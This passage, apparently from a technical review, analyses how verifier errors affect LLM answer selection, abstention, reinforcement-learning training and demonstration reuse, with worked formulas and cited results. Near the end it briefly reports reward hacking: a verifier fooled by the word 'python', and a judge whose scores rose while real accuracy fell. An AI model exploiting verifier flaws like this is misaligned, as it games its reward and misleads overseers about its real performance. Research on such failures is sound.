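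If t is greater than f, accuracy with the fallback starts at p and rises with every draw. Going from N draws to N + 1 adds p(t − s)(1 − s)^(N − 1). The upper limit is still a/s, because the chance that no answer is accepted shrinks to zero.

The fallback is most useful when a test rejects every correct answer, but it works only if the test accepts no wrong answer either. If the test rejects all answers, a system that returns nothing scores zero, while one that returns a rejected answer scores p. But suppose the test accepts 5% of wrong answers. With p = 0.6 and 40 draws, it accepts at least one wrong answer 55% of the time, and in those cases the fallback is not used. The success rate is then 27%, and each further draw lowers it. Xia and colleagues reduce this risk by applying the existing tests first, so a patch that breaks working code cannot be selected just because it passes a faulty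 new test.

### Drawing again or asking a stronger model

When rejected answers are nearly always wrong, only a new answer can help. One option is to send the question to a stronger model. If that model is right with probability r, this adds (1 − s)^N × r to the probability of returning a correct answer, where (1 − s)^N is the probability that all N answers are rejected.

With r = 0.9 and four draws from the weaker model, falling back on the stronger model raises success from 48% to 75% under the balanced verifier, although the stronger model answers only 30% of the time. This is cheaper than using the stronger model alone, but less accurate (75% against 90%), because only 69% of the answers the verifier accepts are correct. Under the strict verifier, 96% of accepted answers are correct, so the combination reaches 93% and beats the stronger model alone.

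The other option is more sampling. Uscidda, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *LATTS*, check a solution one reasoning step at a time and draw up to 32 candidates for each step. They compared four responses when the verifier rejects all 32:

- stop and answer "I don't know"
- continue from the rejected step with the highest score
- delete the previous step and redo it
- start the whole solution again

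On MATH500, with a very strict threshold, redoing the previous step was more accurate than starting again and used less computation. The first two options used less computation than either but were less accurate. This fits the idea that repeated rejections often come from an earlier mistake, in which case more draws from the same point are mostly wasted. Uscidda and colleagues also describe Liao and colleagues' method, in which a stronger model writes the step when the verifier rejects the weaker model's version.

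### Which rejected answer to return

As with accepted answers, the order of independent draws from one prompt doesn't matter, so the first rejected answer, the last one and a random one are each correct with probability q.

Which rejected answer is returned can matter when the prompt changes between draws. Suppose the system adds a worked example after the first draw and the solve rate rises from 0.6 to 0.8, while t and f stay at the strict verifier's values. The first rejected answer then has a 52% chance of being correct, and the last has a 74% chance. If the example instead lowers the solve rate, the first answer is the better choice. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* changes its prompts between rounds and returns the most recent response in a test with noisy labels, so its choice of the last answer could matter.

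The choice also often makes no difference for competition programs, because a program that fails a valid example test is wrong. This means q is zero unless the test is faulty. The baseline of Li and colleagues therefore loses little by returning its last failed version.

#### Votes among rejected answers

A vote uses more information than a random pick because it counts how often each answer occurs. Suppose the strict verifier has rejected four answers, each correct with probability 52%. If all wrong answers differ from one another, the most common answer is correct 77% of the time, with ties broken at random. That would raise overall success at four draws from 77% to 88%. If all wrong answers are the same, the vote is correct 53% of the time, barely better than the 52% for a random pick.

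A vote can also do harm. If q were 30% and the wrong answers all agreed, the vote would be right only 22% of the time. So voting is a good choice when the verifier rejects many correct answers, but a poor one when most of the rejected answers repeat the same mistake.

#### Best-of-N has a fallback built in

Best-of-N returns the highest-scored answer, so it always returns something. An acceptance threshold does not change which answer it returns. If any answers are accepted, the highest-scored answer is among them, and if none are, best-of-N returns the highest-scored rejected answer.

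Binary labels produce many ties, and Dorner and colleagues define best-of-N to break ties at random. If any answers are labeled 1, the system picks at random among these accepted answers. If every label is 0, it picks at random among all N rejected answers, which is the random fallback.

The algebra agrees. Iyengar derives the accuracy of best-of-N when scores fall into any number of bins and ties break at random. With b running over the bins from lowest to highest, it is

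accuracy = sum over b of (R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N) × (share of answers in bin b that are correct),

where R_b is the probability that a draw lands in bin b or a lower one, and R is zero below the lowest bin. The difference in brackets is the chance that the best of the N scores falls in bin b. With two bins, the rejected bin contributes (1 − s)^N × q and the accepted bin contributes (1 − (1 − s)^N) × a/s, which together make the success formula with a fallback.

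So a comparison between best-of-N and rejection sampling on binary labels, with the same limit on draws, may measure only the effect of the fallback. In the strict example at four draws, best-of-N scores 77% and rejection sampling scores 54% with the same generator and verifier.

### When no answer is better than a guess

These success rates treat a wrong answer and an empty result as equally bad. Suppose instead that a right answer is worth 1, an empty result 0, and a wrong answer costs c. Returning a rejected answer is then worth q − c(1 − q) on average, which is positive only if

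q > c/(1 + c).

If a wrong answer is as harmful as a right one is useful, q must exceed 50%. If it is four times as harmful (c = 4), q must exceed 80%.

The strict verifier's q of 52% only just passes the test at c = 1. At c = 4, a system with four draws averages 0.44 per question if it returns nothing when no answer is accepted, and −0.17 if it returns a rejected answer instead. With the balanced verifier, returning a rejected answer raises the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 3% of the reward for a right one.

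The same inequality applies to accepted answers, with the precision a/s in place of q. The balanced verifier has a precision of 69%, so returning an accepted answer is justified only while c is below 2.25. Above that, the system does best not to answer at all.

Stroebl and colleagues observed this in an experiment on HumanEval. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct program, subtracted between 0 and 8 for a wrong one that passed the tests, and gave 0 if no program passed. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero. Their verifier never rejected a correct program, so returning nothing when no program passed was the right rule at any penalty above 0. If a verifier sometimes rejects correct programs, returning a rejected program could be worthwhile when the penalty is low.

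Google's repair system has the same tradeoff, with a human reviewer's time at stake. It can abstain at two points. Before any repair attempt, a language model reads the bug report and estimates the chance of success, and the system skips the bug if that estimate is below 50%. After an attempt, the checks discard weak patches.

Cambronero and colleagues tested both stages on 174 human-reported bugs. A single attempt with no filtering fixed about 20 of them (11.3%). The strictest combination left patches for only 12 bugs, of which about 6 were correct (53%). If every attempt yields a patch, filtering loses about 13 fixes and spares reviewers about 149 bad patches. Filtering is worthwhile if the harm from a bad patch is more than about 9% of the value of a fix.

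To estimate q, someone has to label rejected answers from questions on which the verifier rejected everything. Rejected answers from other questions may give a poor estimate, because a question with no accepted answers is more likely to be hard or to be one on which the verifier is unusually strict.

### A single attempt on SWE-bench Verified

Without a fallback, a filter can lower the share of problems solved by discarding correct answers, as in the earlier example from SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened set of GitHub issues. Iyengar took one patch from a 32-billion-parameter coding agent for each of 492 issues and used a language model to estimate the probability that each patch was correct. Discarding every patch with an estimate below 0.5 cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%.

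If nothing is returned when the verifier rejects a patch, the success rate at N = 1 is tp averaged over issues. We can therefore infer from the two figures that the verifier accepted 77% of the correct patches. Returning the rejected patch would bring the success rate back to exactly 32.5%. Iyengar's planner, which picks the threshold for each number of attempts, uses no verifier when there is only one attempt.

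The filter may still have been useful despite the drop, because this score gives no credit for withholding a wrong patch. Suppose, for illustration, that the filter also rejected 80% of the wrong patches. Then 12% of the rejected patches would be correct, and withholding all the rejected patches would be worthwhile whenever the harm from a wrong patch was more than about 14% of the benefit from a correct one.

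### How papers score an empty result

Papers follow different conventions when no answer is accepted, and the choice can change a curve more than the verifier does. Iyengar counts an empty result as a failure. Dorner and colleagues, in their tests on whole datasets, stop rejection sampling after 25 tries and mark an empty output as wrong. A threshold that accepts one sample in five leaves 0.4% of cases empty after 25 tries, but one that accepts one in twenty leaves 28% empty. Marking empty outputs as wrong therefore lowers rejection sampling's score at strict thresholds, but doesn't affect best-of-N, which always returns an answer. Rejection sampling still did better than best-of-N for the same average number of samples, until the gap closed at larger budgets.

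Cambronero and colleagues' main measure excludes bugs with no surviving patch. On that measure, their strictest patch filter, used without the earlier prediction stage, raised the success rate from 14% to 29%. But across all bugs, the chance that a single attempt produced a correct patch that also survived the filter fell by seven percentage points. The main measure is useful to a reviewer, but someone waiting for bugs to be fixed needs the rate across all bugs.

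Applied to the strict verifier from the first table, the conventions give very different results:

| What happens to an empty result | Used by | 1 draw | 4 draws | 16 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It counts as a failure | Iyengar; Dorner and colleagues | 18% | 54% | 92% |
| It earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 1 | Stroebl and colleagues, at a cost of 1 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| The system returns a rejected answer instead | *T1* | 60% | 77% | 94% |
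| It drops out of the average | Cambronero and colleagues | 96% | 96% | 96% |

With the same generator, verifier and samples, going from one draw to sixteen appears to gain 74 points under the first convention, 34 with a fallback, and none when empty results are excluded.

The convention can also change which verifier looks better. In the earlier comparison at a solve rate of 20%, the verifier with no false positives overtook the one with no false negatives at the twelfth draw. It overtakes at the tenth if the system returns a rejected answer instead of nothing. This fallback helps only the verifier with no false positives, because the other never rejects a correct answer.

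## How label errors add up across easy and hard questions

The formulas so far describe one question with a fixed solve rate. A benchmark mixes questions that the model usually gets right with questions it almost never does, so putting the average solve rate into the success formula usually gives too high a forecast for the whole set.

Even with a perfect verifier, an average solve rate can overstate how many problems repeated sampling will solve. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves 27% of MATH problems per attempt on average. If every problem had that solve rate, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Using each problem's measured solve rate gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

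### What an average solve rate hides

Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 40% solve rate, and half are hard, with a 2% solve rate. The verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones in both groups. The system returns the first accepted answer, and an empty result counts as a failure. The last column shows the forecast if every question had the average solve rate of 21%.

| Draws | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average of the two | Forecast from the average solve rate |
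|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 2% | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 57% | 3% | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 76% | 6% | 41% | 50% |
| 8 | 85% | 10% | 47% | 65% |
| 16 | 86% | 13% | 50% | 70% |
| No limit | 86% | 16% | 51% | 71% |

The forecast is exact for one draw but 20 points too high in the long run. The bottom row gives the precision, which is 0.86 on easy questions and 0.16 on hard ones, for an average of 0.51.

A small pilot study can produce the same mistake. If a researcher draws one answer per question and checks the accepted ones by hand, 71% of them will be correct. Most of those accepted answers are to easy questions, because the verifier accepts 42% of answers to easy questions and only 12% of answers to hard ones. A system that keeps drawing until the verifier accepts an answer eventually returns one for every question, so half of the answers it returns are to hard questions.

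The error always goes in this direction if t and f are the same for every question and t is larger than f. The success rate can be rewritten as

success = t/(t − f) × [1 − (1 − s)^N − f × (1 + (1 − s) + … + (1 − s)^(N − 1))],

where s, the chance that the verifier accepts a draw, rises in a straight line with p. Apart from constants and straight-line terms, the bracket contains only powers of 1 − s with minus signs in front. Those powers curve upward, so success as a function of p curves downward. The average height of such a curve over several solve rates is below its height at the average solve rate. With one draw the curve is a straight line, which is why the first row of the table agrees.

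Mixed difficulty also changes the shape of the coverage curve. On one question with solve rate p, the chance that all N draws are wrong is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially. If solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of that chance is 1/(N + 1). After ten draws, 9% of questions still have no correct answer, while a forecast using the average solve rate of 50% would give 0.1%. When N is large, the hardest questions determine how fast coverage improves. Iyengar shows more generally that if the density of solve rates near zero is proportional to p^(α − 1), the share of questions with no correct answer eventually falls in proportion to N^(−α).

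Switching models doesn't necessarily help with those questions. Across the 128 MATH problems, the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B have a correlation of 0.80, and both models solve 38 of the problems less than 5% of the time. Iyengar calculated that mixing the two models would add 5 points if they failed independently, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

### Late acceptances are more often wrong

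On any single question, an answer accepted on the tenth attempt is as likely to be correct as one accepted on the first, because the draws are independent. Across a set of questions, this is no longer true. Easy questions get an accepted answer early and drop out, so the later attempts go mostly to hard ones. In the two-group example:

| Attempt that produced the first acceptance | Hard questions among those still open | Wrong answers among these acceptances |
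|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 29% |
| 2 | 60% | 35% |
| 4 | 78% | 49% |
| 6 | 89% | 63% |
| 8 | 95% | 73% |
| 10 | 98% | 79% |

The number of rejections is therefore evidence about the question. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, prove a version of this for a verifier that accepts every correct answer. They assume that before any draws, every solve rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and show that the expected chance of a wrong answer rises with the number of attempts before the first acceptance. Under their assumptions the integral has a simple solution:

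chance that the accepted answer is wrong = Nf/(1 + Nf).

With f = 0.1, this chance is 9% for an answer accepted on the first attempt, 33% on the fifth and 50% on the tenth. It exceeds 50% when N is greater than 1/f.

Rao and colleagues also tested the prediction on real answers. They drew up to eight answers per mathematics problem from Qwen3-8B and checked them with an answer matcher. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected answer. Three people with mathematics PhDs reviewed 100 accepted answers from each group, without knowing which group an answer came from. Two language models judged 1,000 from each group.

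| Share of accepted answers judged wrong | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

The human figures resemble those in the invented example only by coincidence. With 100 answers per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could easily be due to chance, but the one between 28% and 49% is about three standard errors. All three rows rise, which supports the prediction.

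The error levels are harder to interpret because only one person reviewed each answer, and the humans found two to four times as many errors as the models did. The matcher checked only final answers, so it would be surprising if half of those it accepted were wrong. Under their prompt, the model judges must fail a correct final answer if the reasoning doesn't support it. If the human reviewers applied the same standard, many of the answers they marked wrong were lucky guesses. Those matter a great deal in training data, but less to a user who only needs the number. The sample also leaves out problems on which the matcher accepted every answer. These are probably the easiest problems, so the share of wrong answers should be lower among all accepted answers than in the sample.

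#### When the verifier also finds hard questions harder

The two-group example assumes that the verifier has the same error rates for both groups. *Variation in Verification* tested whether this holds for language models acting as verifiers.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) divided problems into four equal groups by difficulty. On harder problems, the verifiers recognised a smaller share of the correct answers, while their ability to reject wrong ones showed no consistent trend. One cause was that a verifier often works out its own answer first and sometimes gets it wrong. In the hard group, 39.1% of the false negatives contained such a mistake.

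*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in training, cites a verifier that rejected 0.6% of correct answers in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest quarter. If t falls to 0.51 on the hard questions in the two-group example, precision on those questions drops from 16% to 9%.

Some verifiers are also more lenient on easy questions, which does less harm because there are fewer wrong answers to let through. If f were 15% on the easy questions and 5% on the hard ones, the average precision would be 53% instead of 51%. Iyengar found this kind of leniency in a language model that judges patches on SWE-bench Verified. Estimating its error rates separately for each issue cut the forecast error from 5.35 to 2.74 percentage points.

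### When more attempts make the result worse

If wrong answers carry no penalty, extra attempts never lower the success rate. With a penalty, stopping early can be better because a growing share of the answers accepted on later attempts are wrong.

With a single solve rate, there is no reason to stop partway. Each acceptance is worth the same amount on average at every attempt, so the system should either draw until it gets an acceptance or not start. With mixed difficulty, early acceptances can be worth having while later ones are not. For the two-group example, with a right answer again worth 1, the best limits are:

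| Cost of a wrong answer | Best maximum number of attempts |
|---|---|
| Below 0.18 | No limit |
| 0.25 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 |
| Above 2.4 | 0 |

With a penalty of 1, a limit of four attempts earns 0.18 per question, while drawing without a limit earns 0.01. The forecast from the average solve rate is 0.41 for unlimited drawing, so relying on it would greatly overstate the reward and lead to choosing the worse policy. Limiting attempts is a crude substitute for identifying the hard questions in advance and skipping them, which would earn 0.36.

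Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern when they penalized wrong programs on HumanEval. They replayed each model's 200 programs per task in 1,000 random orders to find the average reward for each limit on attempts, up to 200. The best limit was often below 10, even though the calculation included no penalty for computation. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison.

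Stroebl and colleagues trace this to a split in task difficulty: models solved most tasks either nearly always or rarely, and the tasks left after a few attempts produced more false positives. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose steeply with the number of attempts. It rose slowly for the Code Llama and Command families, which made the best limit on attempts much higher when wrong programs did little harm. They could not explain the difference between models.

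Their appendix contains a two-group model with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total and have a solve rate of 0.87, and hard tasks have a solve rate of 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. The system starts with a 58% belief that a task is easy and updates it by Bayes' rule:

chance that the task is easy after k rejections = 0.58 × b₁^k / (0.58 × b₁^k + 0.42 × b₂^k),

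where b₁ and b₂ are the chances of a rejection on an easy and a hard task, 0.0975 and 0.6525. One rejection lowers the belief from 58% to 17%, and a second lowers it to 3%. Precision is 96% on easy tasks but 37% on hard ones, so another attempt at a hard task loses value on average if a wrong program costs more than about 0.6. The best limit is three attempts at a cost of 0.7, two at a cost of 1 and one at a cost of 2.

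These limits depend on the cost, which Stroebl and colleagues don't estimate for any real deployment. The limits also depend on the tests. If f were close to zero, most answers accepted late on hard tasks would be correct, and a much higher limit would be worthwhile.

### Flipping labels at random

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured how random errors in an otherwise accurate checker degrade answer selection. A 1-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2, answered 512 GSM8K questions 32 times each, and a program checked each answer against the answer key. Hou then reversed each verdict with a fixed probability and used the resulting labels to pick one of the 32 answers to each question. At a rate of 10%, this symmetric flip noise gives t = 0.9 and f = 0.1.

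A single answer was correct 20.9% of the time, and 77.15% of the questions had at least one correct answer among the 32. The table compares the measured accuracy of best-of-32 with two forecasts. The first puts the average solve rate of 20.9% into the success formula. The second assumes that solve rates follow a beta distribution, the family Iyengar uses, with the same average and coverage as Hou's data.

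| Labels flipped | Measured accuracy | Forecast from the average solve rate | Forecast from a spread of solve rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 99.9% | 77% (fitted) |
| 10% | 53.1% | 70.4% | 52% |
| 30% | 28.7% | 38.1% | 32% |
| 50% | 21.1% | 20.9% | 21% |

With perfect labels, best-of-32 selects a correct answer whenever the 32 samples include one. If half of the labels are flipped, they carry no information and the system picks at random. Between those extremes, the forecast from the average solve rate is 9 to 17 points too high. The spread of solve rates accounts for most of that error, although the estimate of its effect uses only two numbers from the experiment and no data from the flipped labels.

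Accuracy depends on how solve rates vary among the solvable questions, as well as on how many questions the model never solves. If 23% of the questions had a solve rate of zero and all the others had 27%, accuracy with 10% of labels flipped would be 59%. The measured figure is lower because many of the solvable questions have only a few correct answers among the 32. When exactly one answer is correct, flipping 10% of the labels leaves about three wrong answers labeled correct, and the system picks the correct one only 27% of the time, compared with about 90% when 16 are correct.

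A majority vote among the 32 answers, which uses no labels, was right 45.5% of the time. A checker with a 10% flip rate did better than voting, and one with a 30% flip rate did much worse. The two methods are equally accurate at some flip rate between these, which would be different for another model or set of questions.

### Why training tolerates the same flips

Developers also use verifier labels to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a verifier labels a model's answers to training questions, and each update makes the accepted answers more likely. Hou trained the same model on GSM8K with flipped labels and always tested it with the accurate checker.

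The comparison below shows how much of the possible gain remained. For selection, the gain is how much best-of-32 improves on a single answer. For training, it is how much the trained model improves on the untrained one. Each training figure comes from one run.

| Labels flipped | Gain kept in selection | Gain kept in training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 91% and 106% |
| 30% | 14% | 61% and 83% |

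Training with accurate labels raised accuracy on the 1,319 test questions from 18.3% to 44.4%. With 10% of labels flipped, the two runs reached 42.1% and 45.9%. A technical failure prevented the same test with 30% flipped, so the 30% figures come from a different set of 1,024 questions at an earlier point in training. On that set, the one usable run with 10% flipped kept 99% of the gain from accurate labels.

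#### Errors that average out

The difference arises partly because selection depends on one choice per question, while training combines many labels. Hou's runs used groups of eight answers, with 32 groups per step and 80 steps, or about 20,000 labels. If the model gets all eight answers to a question wrong, there is a 57% chance that at least one receives an accepting label. A selection system would then return a wrong answer. Training would make the accepted answer slightly more likely, but all eight labels had the same chance of being flipped, so these changes have no consistent direction over many such groups.

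The other reason is the way the training method uses rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Random flips at rate ε change the average reward of a correct answer from 1 to 1 − ε and that of a wrong answer from 0 to ε. This is the same as multiplying all rewards by 1 − 2ε and adding ε. Subtracting the group average removes the added constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the multiplier. For example, if two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 whether the rewards for correct and wrong answers are 1 and 0 or 0.9 and 0.1.

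Hou's claim that this exactly cancels the main effect of the flips and leaves only extra variance is too strong, because GRPO normalises the actual 0 or 1 labels in each group, which differ from their averages. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) point out in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that two kinds of noise can produce the same average rewards but different average advantages.

#### Flips by group and flips by answer

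Plesner and colleagues tested this with Qwen3 8B on MBPP, using 374 programming problems for training and 90 for validation. In their main experiment, they flipped the test results of all 16 answers in a group at once, with some probability. Each flip reverses the sign of every advantage in the group. At a flip rate of 20%, the advantages still have the correct sign four times as often as the wrong one.

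The average validation score late in training was 0.890 with accurate labels. It stayed within one point of that at every flip rate tested up to 20%, and fell by 2.0 points at 30%. The best score in each run fell by 8 points on average at 40% and by 30 points at 50%. The results at low rates are uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Hou flipped answers individually, which harms training more than flipping them in groups. When Plesner and colleagues flipped answers individually at a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for group flips and 0.900 for accurate labels. The untrained model scored 0.487, so training with individual flips kept 91% of the gain from accurate labels, the same share as in the weaker of Hou's two runs.

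Both studies are small. Hou used a single run with accurate labels as the baseline for every percentage, and the model was still improving when the runs ended. Plesner and colleagues had two runs with individual flips, and all their scores come from the same 90 problems. They also did not add noise to the penalty for badly formatted answers, so some of the improvement may be in formatting. That may be why the model improved even with half of the groups flipped.

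#### Errors that don't average out

In both studies, the flips did not depend on the answer's content. Plesner and colleagues also drew new flips each time a problem came up, so no mistake persisted. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that random noise represents practical verifiers poorly because they are usually fixed rules. That study trained models on wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

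Errors that a model can learn to trigger are worse. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the verifier wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Plesner and colleagues saw a milder case when they replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge model. The judge's scores kept rising while the accuracy of the programs fell. The best validation score was 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter judge. Each result comes from one run, and the two judges differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which errors lowered the score.

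Label errors also do more harm when training first selects a few accepted answers and then learns only from those. Rao and colleagues replaced the reference answer with "0" on 20% of their training problems. The model produced answers matching the false reference in 28.1% of cases with 16 draws per problem, compared with 4.3% with two. But after four rounds of training, accuracy was higher with 16 draws (19.1%) than with two (12.7%). They attribute the lower accuracy with two draws to a shortage of usable training examples, so avoiding false positives was not enough by itself to produce higher accuracy.

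Label errors also affect some models more than others. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the labels of 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% with accurate labels, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped.

### How much error is tolerable

Selection depends on the ratio t/f, but in a simple theory of training, the effect of training depends on the difference t − f. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), random errors mainly slow learning as long as t is larger than f. If the two are equal, the model learns nothing from the labels, and if f is larger, training makes it worse.

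The better verifier for selection can therefore be the worse one for training. The earlier strict verifier (t = 0.5, f = 0) is better for selection when there are many draws, but its t − f is only 0.5. The lenient one (t = 1, f = 0.1) has a t − f of 0.9, so in theory it should train a model faster. The theory isn't exact. In code experiments where t − f was 0.3 in each case, Gupta and Joshi report a final score of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for accurate labels.

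For selection, the tolerable rate of label errors also depends on question difficulty. If 90% of accepted answers must be correct, the checker can flip at most 10% of labels on questions with a 50% solve rate, 2.7% at a 20% solve rate, and 0.2% at a 2% solve rate. A checker that flips 10% of labels preserved about nine-tenths of the gain from training in these experiments, but on questions with a 2% solve rate, 84% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

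## Accepted answers reused as demonstrations

A wrong label affects only one question if the system just returns the accepted answer, but it can affect others if the system also shows accepted answers to the model as worked examples. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* describes a method that reuses accepted answers in this way and needs no human-written examples.

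### How the pool of examples grows

1. The model answers every question from a plain prompt that asks it to reason step by step, and a checker scores each answer. This is the warm-up round.
2. When an answer passes, the system records it as final and stops sampling that question.
3. An embedding model turns the text of each question into a vector. For each question, the system finds the three others with the most similar vectors, called its neighbours.
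4. For each unsolved question, the system puts the neighbours' problems and recorded solutions at the top of the prompt and samples again.
5. Newly accepted answers join the pool and the system repeats step 4. A question keeps the same neighbours, but its prompt changes as they are solved. The experiments ran four rounds, including the warm-up.

The paper describes step 4 in two incompatible ways. In the main text, the neighbours come from the questions that are still unsolved, and the prompt shows the most recent answer to each. With an accurate checker, all of those answers would be wrong. In the pseudocode, the neighbours come from the whole question set, and the prompt includes only those with an accepted answer, so it may contain fewer than three examples. The experiments probably followed the pseudocode, because the coding prompt introduces its examples as "previously solved" problems.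 The calculations below also follow the pseudocode.

With the answer key as the checker, the main experiments gave these coverage figures:

| Questions and model | After warm-up | Final, no examples | Final, random examples | Final, neighbours' examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 88.8% | 92.4% | 94.4% | 95.6% |
| MinervaMath, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite with thinking | 41.5% | 52.9% | 52.2% | 66.2% |
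| 60 questions chosen to be unlike one another | 45.0% | 53.3% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

On MinervaMath, a set of 272 quantitative problems, similar examples helped a great deal and random ones did not. On the deliberately mixed set, the gain was one question. The method therefore depends on examples that resemble the question, and the model could most easily repeat mistakes from those same examples.

Coverage can be misleading on multiple-choice questions. In a trial on GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, at least one of eight samples was correct on 85.9% of questions with a fixed prompt and 87.9% with neighbours' examples. Eight random guesses would cover 90%. Examples can therefore raise coverage just by making the answers more varied. Lucky guesses also match the answer key, so flawed reasoning can enter the pool even when every label is right.

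### What one wrong label changes

A false positive makes a wrong answer final and may put it in other questions' prompts. It tends to reach more prompts when more questions remain unsolved. After the warm-up on MATH-500, 56 questions were unsolved and their prompts had room for 168 examples in total, so each of the 500 answers would appear in about a third of a prompt on average. On MinervaMath, with 159 unsolved questions, the average would be 1.8 prompts. A weaker model gives the checker more wrong answers to let through, and because it leaves more questions unsolved, each of those answers reaches more prompts. Answers to questions that resemble many others reach even more.

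A false negative keeps a solved question in the queue, so the system draws more samples for it, and the correct answer isn't added to the pool of examples. The system may then return a wrong answer instead. Suppose the checker flips 5% of labels, the system draws one answer per round, and the checker rejects a correct answer in the second round. Two rounds remain, and if no answer passes, the system returns the last one. It still ends with a correct answer 98% of the time on a question with a 90% solve rate, but only 18% of the time on one with a 10% solve rate. Coverage doesn't reflect this loss, because the correct answer is still among the samples.

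### The test with 5% of labels flipped

The paper includes one experiment with deliberately wrong labels. GPT-4.1-mini answered the MATH-500 questions, a reward model labelled each answer correct or incorrect, and the experimenters flipped each label with a probability of 5%. The resulting labels determined which questions counted as solved and which answers joined the pool. If no answer to a question passed, the system selected the most recent one. Only the final score used the true labels. The paper plots the result as a curve, without giving numbers in the text, and describes it as consistent with the main findings.

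Flipping 5% of labels is a mild test when the model is usually right. The table shows, for different solve rates, how often an accepted answer is wrong and how often at least one in a set of three is wrong. It counts only errors caused by the flips, so the reward model's own mistakes would add to these rates.

| Solve rate | Accepted answers that are wrong | Sets of three with a wrong example |
|---|---|---|
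| 89% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 50% | 5% | 14% |
| 10% | 32% | 69% |
| 2% | 72% | 98% |

The first row describes the MATH-500 test after the warm-up. About 75 questions would go on to the second round, including some the model had already answered correctly. If each prompt has a 2% chance of containing a wrong example, only one or two of the 75 prompts would contain one. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the neighbours of a hard question are often hard too.

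Stopping too early would also have lost few correct answers. The published coverage after each round allows a rough estimate if we assume one draw per question per round and examples that work as well as they did with true labels. About seven of the 500 questions would end with a wrong accepted answer, and the model would otherwise have solved about three of them later, a loss of roughly half a percentage point. With true labels, neighbours' examples beat sampling without examples by 3.2 points. The method could therefore keep its lead in this test even if wrong examples were very harmful.

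MinervaMath would have been a harder test. Only 41.5% of its questions were solved in the warm-up, so with the same flips, about 7% of accepted answers would be wrong and about one prompt in five would contain a wrong example. Hou's flip experiment was harder still, since it started from a solve rate of 21% and flipped up to 50% of labels, but it did not reuse answers as examples.

Two other experiments did not use the answer key. One used Gemini 3 Flash as the checker on MinervaMath, and the other, with GPT-5 Nano on GPQA-Diamond, stopped sampling a question once more than 75% of the answers agreed. Neighbours' examples still helped in both. These tests are more realistic than random flips because a judge's mistakes and a false consensus both depend on what the answers contain. But the paper does not report how often either rule accepted a wrong answer, so we can't tell how much contamination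 the method tolerates.

### Wrong examples in a prompt

The closest precedent is an experiment by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-3 solve the 600 arithmetic word problems in the MultiArith dataset and used its unchecked solutions as examples for the other problems. Each prompt contained eight examples, chosen at random or for their similarity to the question.

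| Prompt | Accuracy on MultiArith |
|---|---|
| No examples | 78.7% |
| Eight similar problems, solved by the model | 82.8% |
| Eight random problems, solved by the model | 86.2% |
| Examples written by people | 91.7% |

Without examples, the model got 128 problems wrong. It still failed on 46.9% of these when given similar examples, compared with 25.8% when given random ones. Zhang and colleagues call this "misleading by similarity". One problem was to find how long a chef needs to cook the remaining potatoes. The similar examples were also about chefs and potatoes, but each mistakenly gave the time for all the potatoes, and the model then did the same.

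Similar examples did better than random ones when the solutions were reliable. The gain was 0.4 points on GSM8K and 3.5 points on AQuA, which both come with human-annotated solutions.

The model's mistakes were also concentrated in certain kinds of problem. Zhang and colleagues sorted the 600 problems into eight groups by similarity, and the model got 52.3% wrong in the worst group. A set of three unchecked examples from that group would include at least one wrong answer 89% of the time. If a checker that randomly flipped 5% of its verdicts filtered the group's answers first, only about 5% of the accepted examples would be wrong. But a judge model that also misread "the rest" could accept all of those mistakes.

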